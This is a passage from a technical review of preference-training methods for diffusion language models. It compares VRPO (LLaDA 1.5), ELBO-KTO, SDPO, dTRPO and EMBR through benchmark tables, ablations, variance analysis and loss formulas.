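| IFEval | 62.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 to 67.4 |

The interval lies entirely above the starting model's score on three of the six tasks (GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval), although *LLaDA 1.5* says this holds for most tasks. On Math the lower end of the interval equals the starting score, and on GPQA and MBPP the interval includes it.

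The main run did better than the three-run mean on every benchmark except Math. Its average gain over these six benchmarks was 2.9 points, compared with a mean of 2.4 for the three runs. The three-run mean is the better estimate of the recipe's gain.

These intervals account only for randomness in training, not for the limited number of test questions, which matters most on the small benchmarks. With 164 problems, a single HumanEval score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, whereas the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.7. So the HumanEval interval is good evidence that the recipe reliably improves performance on these particular problems, but weaker evidence that it improves programming in general.

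The team ran each of the other experiments only once, and the seed runs also help show how much of the difference between those results could be chance. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about a point on a given benchmark. A difference of less than about two points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

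### Decoding settings chosen for each model

For each of the two models on each benchmark, the team tried five answer lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens and five block lengths from 8 to 128, as well as generation without blocks, and reported the best result. Both models were tuned this way, so the procedure doesn't obviously favor either one. But the highest of more than 20 scores is partly due to luck, and the amount of luck can differ between models.

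The resulting settings differ on seven of the nine benchmarks. Only Arena-Hard and AlignBench used the same settings for both.

| Benchmark | Best setting for fine-tuned LLaDA | Best setting for LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 tokens in blocks of 8 | 256 tokens in blocks of 16 |
| Math | 512 tokens in blocks of 64 | 1,024 tokens in blocks of 128 |
| GPQA | 64 tokens in one block | 256 tokens in blocks of 16 |
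| HumanEval | 512 tokens in one block | 512 tokens in blocks of 32 |
| MBPP | 256 tokens in one block | 512 tokens in blocks of 32 |
| IFEval | 512 tokens in one block | 512 tokens in blocks of 32 |
| MT-Bench | 512 tokens in blocks of 32 | 256 tokens in blocks of 16 |

Fine-tuned LLaDA did best with a single block on four benchmarks, while LLaDA 1.5 did not do best with that setting on any. On GPQA, fine-tuned LLaDA did best with an answer length of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, while LLaDA 1.5 did best with 256. Preference training may have taught the model to use longer answers. In one of the two published preference pairs, the preferred response explains its answer and the rejected one gives only a letter.

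Whether LLaDA 1.5 beats the older model depends on the sampler. In the earlier comparison of three samplers, it led by more than 4 points on HumanEval and IFEval with block-by-block decoding but trailed by more than 2 with confidence-based decoding over the whole response. The headline gains of 3.0 and 4.0 compare the older model under confidence-based decoding with LLaDA 1.5 under block-by-block decoding. That favors the older model more than block-by-block decoding for both would. The comparison is reasonable for someone who would tune the decoding for either model before using it, but it doesn't show that LLaDA 1.5 is better under every fixed setting.

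Changes to decoding can also raise scores as much as training does. LLaDA tends to end its answers too early, so the team set the confidence of the end-of-text token to zero. Without any training, this raised the older model's HumanEval score from 47.6 to 49.4, a gain of three problems, and preference training then added five more.

The published table of settings covers only fine-tuned LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, so we can't tell whether the naive DPO model received the same tuning. If it didn't, the comparison understates how well naive DPO works.

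### Tests by other groups

Two groups have since compared the released models, using the same decoding for both. Lee, Jin and Han (*Balance-Aware Pivot Selection for Parallel Diffusion LLM Decoding*, 2026) tested them with standard decoding and six accelerated methods, using blocks of 32 tokens and answers of up to 256 tokens. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*dTRPO*, 2026) tested them without worked examples in the prompt.

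The table shows how much higher LLaDA 1.5 scored than fine-tuned LLaDA in each test.

| Benchmark | *LLaDA 1.5* | Lee and colleagues, standard decoding | Lee and colleagues, average of seven decoders | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4.7 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Math | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| HumanEval | +3.0 | +3.7 | +1.5 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | +1.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
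| IFEval | +4.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | +6.3 |

(Lee and colleagues used a 500-problem subset of Math. Zhang and colleagues used versions of HumanEval and MBPP with additional tests.)

The improvement on IFEval is the most robust. LLaDA 1.5 scored higher with all seven decoders, by between 0.2 and 3.9 points, and by 34 prompts in the test without worked examples. On HumanEval, it scored higher with most decoders but slightly lower with two of the seven. MBPP and Math scores show no clear change.

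The large gain on GSM8K did not reappear. With standard decoding, the two models were only three problems apart, mainly because fine-tuned LLaDA did better than before. Lee and colleagues measured 81.7 for it, compared with the 78.6 that the original team obtained after tuning. LLaDA 1.5 scored 81.9, a little below its original 83.3. The starting model's score on this benchmark therefore depends on the test setup, and part of the reported gain may too.

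GSM8K scores are very sensitive to details of the prompt. In one check, *PIG* (2026) reports that the same LLaDA model got 72% of GSM8K problems right with its own chat template and 31% with a plain prompt. Scoring rules also matter, since about a third of the model's answers lacked the marker that strict GSM8K scoring requires before the final number. Under such rules, a model could gain several points by learning to format its answers more reliably, without getting better at arithmetic.

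The independent tests also have limits. They capped answers at 256 tokens, half the length that worked best for LLaDA 1.5 on HumanEval, MBPP and IFEval, and both models scored far lower on HumanEval (36.0 and 39.6) than in the original tests. On GPQA, Zhang and colleagues measured 19.2% for both models, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so these scores probably reflect problems with answer format more than scientific knowledge. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the models scored 6.1 and 6.5. Neither group tested naive DPO on LLaDA, so these results can't show how much variance reduction contributed.

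### Separating the sampling budget from mask sharing

Naive DPO uses one masked copy per ELBO estimate and separate masks for the policy and reference, while LLaDA 1.5 uses eight copies and shared masks. Because both settings change, the headline comparison can't show the effect of each. The ablation runs include three other combinations, which together with the headline results let us compare shared and separate masks with one copy and with four.

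| Benchmark | 1 copy, separate masks (naive DPO) | 1 copy, shared masks | 4 copies, separate masks | 4 copies, shared masks | 8 copies, shared masks (LLaDA 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.7 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Math | 41.6 | 41.7 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 34.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 48.2 | 50.6 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
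| IFEval | 62.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Average of the seven above | 45.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| AlignBench | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

Increasing the number of copies from one to four raised the average by 1.4 points with separate masks and by 1.5 with shared ones. Sharing masks raised it by 0.7 points with one copy and by 0.8 with four. The two effects are roughly additive, and the effect of using four copies instead of one is about twice as large. Going from four copies to eight added only 0.4 points.

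Most of the benefit of sharing comes from HumanEval. With one copy, sharing improved HumanEval by 2.4 points, IFEval by 1.9 and Arena-Hard by 1.6, but lowered GSM8K by 0.6 and MBPP by 0.8. With four copies, it improved HumanEval by 4.2 points (seven problems) and MBPP by 1.6. Without HumanEval, the average benefit shrinks to 0.4 points with one copy and 0.2 with four. Only the HumanEval differences exceed the two-point threshold from the seed runs.

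Sharing masks adds no computation, whereas using four copies takes about four times as much as using one. Spreading the copies over different timesteps also adds no computation, and the team tested this in two further runs. With shared masks and four copies, the average was 46.5 when all the copies had the same timestep, 47.2 with two timesteps, and 47.9 with four. The score with one timestep was hardly better than the 46.4 for a single copy, which agrees with the earlier variance formula.

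A weakness of the budget comparison is that runs with more copies also used more computation. The team didn't test using the same computation to train naive DPO on more pairs or with larger batches. We therefore know that a larger budget improves a run on a fixed set of pairs, but not whether it is the best use of the computation.

### Why noisier scores did so little harm

The run with four copies and separate masks gave the most surprising results. Its preference scores had about a thousand times the variance of those in the run with shared masks, and its training loss was in the tens. Yet five of the seven percentage scores changed by less than two points, and HumanEval fell by 4.2 points. The seventh, Arena-Hard, rose to 15.6, the best result of any run, including LLaDA 1.5.

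*LLaDA 1.5* explains this by distinguishing optimization from generalization. It argues that variance reduction helps the model fit the preference data, but benchmark scores also depend on how well the model generalizes to new tasks. Separate masks might help it generalize by exposing it to more varied data.

The ablation results give little support to the idea that variety helps. As noted in the section on mask sharing, the additional masks go to the reference model, which doesn't learn from them. If variety did help, separate masks should also help at least as much with a single copy, when variety is scarcest. But with a single copy, the model scored 11.9 on Arena-Hard with separate masks and 13.5 with shared ones.

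The high Arena-Hard score may be due to chance. With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 15%, a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of 1.7 points over the run with shared masks. The team didn't repeat either run.

The lack of damage elsewhere does need an explanation, and gradient noise is a better candidate than variety. Sharing reduced the variance of the score about a thousandfold but that of the gradient only about fourfold, because the loss limits each pair's weight.

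Among the five ablation runs with shared masks, lower score variance always went with a higher benchmark average. The sixth run, which used separate masks, came fourth overall. Based on score variance, it should have come last by a wide margin. Based on gradient variance, it should have come fifth, just ahead of the run with a single shared copy, which is much closer to the actual result. Six single runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that people who want to predict benchmark results should measure gradient variance as well as score variance.

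Another possibility is that most of the benchmarks respond only weakly to preference training of any kind. Math scores stayed between 41.6 and 42.6 for naive DPO and all six ablation runs. A benchmark whose scores hardly change can't show whether one method is better than another, even if the underlying difference is large.

### Training data and the missing control

All the LLaDA results discussed so far come from training on the same 350,000 internal preference pairs, in which outputs from stronger language models replaced some of the chosen responses. The model could have improved by imitating those outputs, without learning anything from the contrast with the rejected responses. The training recipe also includes a small fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. Measuring the effect of imitation would require a control model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, and *LLaDA 1.5* doesn't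 report one.

Naive DPO on the same pairs gained only 0.5 points on average, so good data alone did not produce the results of LLaDA 1.5. But naive DPO is an imperfect substitute for the control, because its updates are so noisy that they could spoil what the model learns from the chosen responses.

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the missing control, but on a different model. They trained Fast-dLLM-v2, a block diffusion model converted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500,000 public preference pairs, and compared VRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

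| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Math | 60.3 | 58.5 | 63.3 |
| GPQA | 20.7 | 12.6 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.1 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| MBPP+ | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 |
| IFEval | 62.1 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
| MT-Bench | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

VRPO raised five of these seven scores and fine-tuning lowered the same five, so imitation can't account for the gains in this case. However, the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score was 1.0, the lowest possible grade, which suggests that it had largely stopped giving usable answers. A better-tuned control might have done much better. VRPO slightly lowered both programming scores, by three HumanEval problems and four MBPP problems, so its improvement on HumanEval with LLaDA doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

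*LLaDA 1.5* also reports training LLaDA on a public set of mathematics preference pairs, Math Step DPO 10K. VRPO raised GSM8K by 0.2 points and Math by 0.4, while naive DPO lowered them by 1.5 and 0.1. The paper describes the VRPO results as consistent improvements, but 0.2 points is about three GSM8K problems, well below the variation between seeds. A simpler reading is that VRPO left the model about as good as before and naive DPO made it slightly worse at school mathematics.

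On GSM8K, the data made more difference than the method:

| GSM8K score | Naive DPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Public mathematics pairs | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Internal pairs | 80.7 | 83.3 |

Switching from naive DPO to VRPO added 1.7 points on the public pairs and 2.6 on the internal ones. Switching from public to internal pairs added 3.6 points with naive DPO and 4.5 with VRPO. Part of the gain from the internal pairs reflects the amount of data. With the same training settings, the 10,000 public pairs allow only about 160 updates, compared with 5,470 for the internal set, so the policy had little opportunity to change in the public run. That run is therefore a weak test of VRPO, but it shows that the method doesn't produce large gains by itself.

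Some of the internal pairs may also resemble benchmark prompts. One of the two published examples asks for a reply in capital letters, the same kind of instruction that IFEval tests. If the data contain many such prompts, the robust gain on IFEval shows that the model improved at a kind of instruction it was trained on, and is weaker evidence that it improved at other kinds. The description of the filtering mentions removing near-duplicates within the dataset, but not removing prompts that overlap with the benchmarks. The pairs are not public, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

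Training on responses from strong language models could also raise Arena-Hard and AlignBench scores through style alone, because these models tend to write long, well-organized answers, which judge models often favor. On AlignBench, naive DPO already achieved 0.4 of the 0.5-point gain, which suggests that most of the gain there came from the training data.

### VRPO and DPO on another model

A second retraining study, *AR-MAP*, compared VRPO with an ordinary version of DPO for diffusion models. It applied each to SDAR-8B-Instruct, a block diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one, using public datasets for helpfulness, truthfulness and mathematics. The model averaged 57.1 across six benchmarks before training, 66.7 after DPO and 70.3 after VRPO.

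VRPO's lead over DPO was largest on the benchmarks judged by a model. It led by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the tested model's answers, and by 7.0 on Arena-Hard. It also led by 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its lead was 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on a 500-problem version of Math. On IFEval, DPO scored higher, with 66.3 to VRPO's 65.6.

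This is the best independent evidence that VRPO improves on simpler ELBO-based DPO, since both methods started from the same model. The pattern differs from the one on LLaDA, where VRPO beat naive DPO by 4.2 points on IFEval but by only 2.4 on Arena-Hard. (The two sets of Arena-Hard scores aren't directly comparable, because *AR-MAP* measured win rates with a judging prompt from another study.) The size of VRPO's advantage and the tasks on which it appears therefore seem to depend on the model and the data. The comparison also tested VRPO only as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the larger budget and how much from mask sharing.

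## Other ways to train on preference data

LLaDA 1.5 keeps the DPO loss and uses its computation to get better estimates of the four ELBOs. Other methods that learn from a fixed dataset change the loss, the kind of label or the set of tokens they score. There are few such methods so far. *DARE* (2026) presents a software framework for post-training diffusion language models. It gives VRPO as its example of training on human preferences, and most of the other methods it lists use reinforcement learning.

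### ELBO-KTO: good and bad labels instead of pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but much real feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, learns from such labels. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* adapts KTO to masked diffusion by replacing log-probabilities with ELBOs.

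Let $\hat{r}$ be the policy's estimated ELBO gain over the reference on one response, and let $s$ be 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The ELBO-KTO loss is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_s \Big[ 1 - \sigma\big( \beta \, s \, (\hat{r} - \bar{r}) \big) \Big]$$

The weights $\lambda_s$ can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and both are 1 in the main experiments. The baseline $\bar{r}$ is the reference point. The original KTO uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which takes too much compute to estimate for a diffusion model. ELBO-KTO instead uses the average gain in the current batch and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

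Suppose a batch has two good responses with gains of 3 and 1, and two bad ones with gains of 0 and −2. The baseline is their average, 0.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, the first good response has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.5) = 0.38$, and the bad response with a gain of 0 has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1) = 0.48$. If all four gains were 20 higher, the baseline would also rise by 20 and the losses would stay the same. Without the baseline, that bad response would be on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the gradient is about a fourteenth of its maximum, so the policy would learn very little from it despite having made it far more likely.

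The team presents the baseline as a way to reduce variance. For a batch of $m$ responses, the noise in a centered gain has variance $\frac{m-1}{m}(v - c)$, where $v$ is the variance of one gain estimate and $c$ is the covariance between the estimates for two responses. No other baseline shared by the whole batch gives a lower variance. But with independent masks, $c$ is zero, so the baseline removes only an eighth of the noise variance in the team's batches of eight. It still raised win rates by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points in three pairs of runs. Most of that benefit probably comes from keeping the gains on the steep part of the sigmoid.

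Unlike DPO, ELBO-KTO compares gains across different prompts, so effects that depend only on the prompt don't cancel. If training raises the ELBO of every response to one prompt, good or bad, a single average can't correct for it.

ELBO-KTO is also more sensitive to noise than DPO. DPO gives a large weight to a pair with a very negative score, whereas the slope of the KTO loss approaches zero when the centered gain is far from zero in either direction. At $\beta = 0.2$, the noise calculated earlier for separate masks (a standard deviation of about 165 in the gain) would reduce the average slope from 0.25 to about 0.01 for a response with a centered gain of zero. ELBO-KTO therefore adopts VRPO's methods for reducing variance, including mask sharing.

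Each response takes $2n$ forward passes, half as many as a pair, so splitting a pair into two labeled responses saves memory but not computation. The team saved more memory by computing the reference model's estimates in advance, as described earlier. Computing them for about 13,500 responses with eight copies each took 37 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and training took another 172 minutes.

The experiments started from LLaDA 8B Instruct and used two public datasets: kto-mix-14k, which comes with good and bad labels, and UltraFeedback-Binary, whose 61,100 training pairs the team split into separately labeled responses. For held-out prompts, gpt-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, once in each order. A model won only if its answer was preferred both times, and ties counted as half a win.

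| Answers compared with LLaDA 8B Instruct | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's good responses | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's bad responses | 47.3% | 40.0% |

With a newer judge, gpt-4.1-mini, the win rates were 63.8% and 62.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge model. However, the win rates aren't adjusted for response length, which can bias such judges. The model trained on UltraFeedback-Binary also improved on GSM8K, from 79.5 to 82.8, while its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

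ELBO-KTO's lead over LLaDA 1.5 is weak evidence about which objective is better, because ELBO-KTO trained on examples from the same sources as the test prompts and LLaDA 1.5 did not. The comparison lacks a DPO run on the original UltraFeedback pairs with the same number of masked copies, which would show how much is lost by discarding the pairing. DPO requires pairs, so it is not an alternative to ELBO-KTO when the data are unpaired.

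### SDPO: a separate preference problem at each timestep

*Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDPO (unrelated to the Diffusion-SDPO used for images), which avoids estimating the probability of a whole response. SDPO takes one masked copy of a response and treats the mask predictor's predictions for the complete response as a separate policy. The probability of the response under this policy is exactly the product of the predicted probabilities of its masked tokens, and computing it takes one forward pass.

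At every timestep, SDPO then solves the usual problem of maximizing reward with a KL penalty. It can use any number $N$ of responses to a prompt, each with a numerical reward $r_i$:

$$\ell_{\text{SDPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} \, \log \frac{e^{\tilde{r}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde{r}_j}}, \qquad \tilde{r}_i = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{k \text{ masked}} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,k})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,k})}$$

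The first fraction turns the rewards into target shares. Three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is lowest when the policy's gains over the reference produce the same shares. For a preference pair, the target shares are 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, so the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\tilde{r}_w - \tilde{r}_l)$.

This is the D2-DPO loss, i.e. one-copy ELBO-based DPO with the same masks and timestep for both responses. SDPO gives this loss a new justification, because averaging over timesteps outside the log-sigmoid is exactly right if each timestep is a separate problem.

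Han and colleagues prove that solving all the separate problems also solves the problem for whole generation paths. The proof assumes that the reward of a path is a particular sum of rewards for its steps, which differs from the reward of the finished response. The two had a correlation of 0.78 on 150 generated DNA sequences. A real mask predictor may also be unable to represent the optimum, because it predicts each token independently. For example, if judges like "she sells" and "they sell" but dislike "she sell" and "they sells", the ideal policy at a fully masked step would put nearly all its probability on the two good combinations, which independent predictions cannot do.

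The language experiment trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for two epochs on UltraFeedback pairs, with $\beta = 1$ and a batch size of 256. Each pair takes four forward passes per epoch.

| Benchmark | LLaDA 8B Instruct | D2-DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| IFEval | 52.9 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 10.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

SDPO improved all three scores under decoding settings chosen for the starting model on GSM8K. Its 3.1-point lead over D2-DPO on GSM8K must come from settings, implementation or chance, because the two published losses are the same for pairs.

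Han and colleagues tested VRPO only on DNA and protein design. In the protein task, the median predicted stability was 1.40 for SDPO, 0.55 for VRPO and 0.50 for D2-DPO. But SDPO also had many scored responses for each protein and a second round of training on newly generated ones. When SDPO used only two responses at a time and skipped the second round, its stability was 0.53, about the same as VRPO and D2-DPO. With 25 responses it rose to 1.12. SDPO's advantage seems to come from using many numerical rewards at once, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide.

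### dTRPO: scoring only newly revealed tokens

The ELBO scores every masked token in a copy, although a sampler reveals only a few of them at its next step. dTRPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, scores only those few. It applies DPO to generation paths, which requires the ratio of a path's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

Consider one step from timestep 0.75 to 0.5 in the original reverse process. Each masked token is revealed with probability 1/3 and stays masked with probability 2/3. Suppose three tokens are masked and the step reveals one, to which the policy gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.5. The probabilities of the step are

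$$\text{policy: } \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.089, \qquad \text{reference: } \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.074$$

Their ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The factors of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel because they depend on the masking schedule, not the model, so only the newly revealed tokens affect the ratio.

A path has many steps, and dTRPO samples one per block. In the experiments each block has 32 tokens and $T = 10$ steps, and each step reveals three tokens. With $I_k$ for the tokens revealed at the sampled step of block $k$, the loss is

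$$\ell_{\text{dTRPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, T \, [\, S(y_w) - S(y_l) \,] \big), \qquad S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in I_k} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{k,i} \mid x, y_{<k}, y_{t_k,k})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,i} \mid x, y_{<k}, y_{t_k,k})}$$

The factor $T$ compensates for using one step out of ten. The attention mask described for LLaDA2.0 lets the network process one masked version of every block in a single pass. A preference pair therefore needs four passes, one for each response under each model, compared with 32 for VRPO with eight copies. Training took about five hours on 64 A100 GPUs and updated only some of the layers, which gave better results than updating all of them.

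The proof that the estimate is unbiased covers a fixed path. The path's log-ratio is a sum over its steps, so the value at one random step, multiplied by the number of steps, equals that sum on average. This doesn't give the log-probability ratio of the response, which depends on all the paths leading to it.

A second problem is that the schedule factors cancel only if the choice of positions doesn't depend on the model, but dTRPO picks the three positions with the most confident predictions. Suppose the policy is most confident about "sells" and the reference about "she". Under a strict confidence rule, the reference would never reveal "sells" first, so the exact ratio for that step would be infinite, whatever the two token probabilities are.

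The published algorithm appears to mask tokens at random before it applies the confidence rule. If so, it also counts tokens unevenly, whereas a real path reveals every token once. With random masks, the algorithm selects the easiest token in a block whenever it is masked, about 5.5 times over the ten steps, but selects the hardest only about 0.1 times. The loss would then mostly compare the models on tokens that are easy to predict.

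Picking the revealed tokens at random removes these problems, along with most of what is new about the method. The estimate's average is then close to a difference of block ELBOs, and the estimate should be noisier than the usual one because it uses fewer of the masked tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried this variant and found generally small differences from the confidence rule. They take this as evidence that the violated assumption does little harm. The small differences also suggest that following the decoder's choices isn't the main reason for the method's good results.

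The table adds dTRPO and "Averaged DPO" to the earlier test of VRPO on Fast-dLLM-v2. Averaged DPO averages the log-probabilities of the masked tokens instead of estimating their sum.

| Benchmark | VRPO | Averaged DPO | dTRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Math | 63.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| GPQA | 24.2 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 57.3 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| MBPP+ | 50.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 |
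| LiveCodeBench | 12.9 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 7.3 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

dTRPO matched or beat VRPO everywhere. Its clearest leads are 37 problems on GSM8K and ten on HumanEval+. The lead on GPQA is 12 questions, but VRPO's score there is slightly below chance, so answer format may again explain part of the difference. On the two judged benchmarks and IFEval, which are closest to what preference training is for, the methods were practically equal.

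All methods used the same base model, data and training settings, but this doesn't make the test equally fair to each. Zhang and colleagues write that the forward pass was identical across the trained models, which implies that VRPO ran with one masked copy per ELBO. The table therefore compares dTRPO with a low-compute version of VRPO, at equal compute. In the ablations on LLaDA, going from one shared copy to eight raised the average score by two points. Using the same $\beta$ also puts averaged DPO at a disadvantage, or at least makes it a different test, because an average over hundreds of tokens is hundreds of times smaller than their sum.

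dTRPO also leads a baseline labeled "ELBO" by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on IFEval. That baseline is the supervised fine-tuning run described earlier, so the gap doesn't show that ELBOs are a poor basis for DPO. The base model's Arena-Hard score is uncertain too. It is 1.26 in the main table and 6.79 in a table on speed, which would make dTRPO's gain either 6.2 points or 0.6. Since 6.79 is also the main table's score for Dream, a copying error seems likely.

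### EMBR: matching differences in reward

Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, objects that ELBO-based DPO subtracts one lower bound on a log-probability from another, and the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference between the log-probabilities. Lowering the ELBO-based loss is therefore not guaranteed to lower the true loss.

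The objection is correct, but it doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

Shankar's alternative, EMBR, uses the same relation as DPO: under the optimal policy, the difference between two responses' log-probability gains equals the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$. The pairwise version of EMBR penalizes the squared distance from this target:

$$\ell_{\text{EMBR}} = \Big( \big[ g(y) - g(y') \big] - \frac{r(y) - r(y')}{\beta} \Big)^2$$

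Here $g$ is the policy's gain over the reference, as in DPO. If the rewards differ by 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the target is 5. A difference in gains of 3 has a loss of 4, and a difference of 8 has a loss of 9, so training reduces the difference when it exceeds the target. DPO would keep increasing the difference, though more and more weakly. But EMBR requires a number for how much better one response is, which a preference pair doesn't contain.

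Substituting ELBOs into this loss would raise the same objection. One variant, EMBR-U, therefore uses the ELBO and an upper bound on each log-probability to compute the range in which the expression in large parentheses must lie, then squares the end of the range farther from zero. The result can't be lower than the true loss, but it can be much higher. If the two bounds are 2 apart for each of the four log-probabilities, the range is 8 wide, so a policy that meets its target exactly could still have a computed loss of 16.

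The guarantee also requires exact bounds. The upper bound contains the logarithm of an average over maskings, and estimating that average from a few masked copies makes its logarithm too low on average, so the estimated "upper bound" can fall below the true log-probability. (The printed formula has another logarithm inside the average, presumably a misprint, since the outer logarithm would then act on a negative number.) Both bounds can use the same predictions, so a pair needs $4n$ forward passes, as in ELBO-based DPO.

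For the offline experiment, Shankar trained LLaDA 8B on responses that another model had generated during reinforcement learning, with their rewards.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO-based DPO | 58.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| EMBR, pairwise with ELBOs | 63.1 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| EMBR-U | 68.5 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

EMBR-U did best of the three on every benchmark. On GSM8K, the same paper gives untuned LLaDA scores of 68.7, 76.7 and 78.2, depending on the answer length. Even the best offline method scores below the lowest of these, so the experiment may show which method did the least damage. The paper also lists VRPO at 63.9 on GSM8K and attributes the number to the LLaDA 1.5 work, whose own result was 83.3, so that row can't be used for comparison. EMBR did better when trained on fresh responses from the current policy, reaching 83.8 on GSM8K, but that is a different setting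 from learning from a fixed dataset.

### Choosing a method

None of the four papers tests its method against any of the other three, and their scores aren't comparable. For example, untuned LLaDA scores 79.5 on GSM8K in the ELBO-KTO paper and 78.6 in the SDPO paper. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the available data and computation.

| Method | Forward passes | Better choice when | Main reason for caution |
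|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 32 per pair with eight copies | The data are pairs and the budget allows several copies | Higher cost; one copy may be enough for some models |
| ELBO-KTO | 16 per response with eight copies | Each response has only a good or bad label | No test against DPO on the same data |
| SDPO | 4 per pair, or 2 per response | Each prompt has many responses with numerical rewards | With pairs, it is the same as one-copy DPO |
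| dTRPO | 4 per pair | The model generates in blocks and computation is limited | Biased token choice; no test against VRPO with eight copies |
| EMBR | 4 per pair for each masked copy | Rewards are numerical and overshooting them is a concern | Offline GSM8K score below that of the untuned model |
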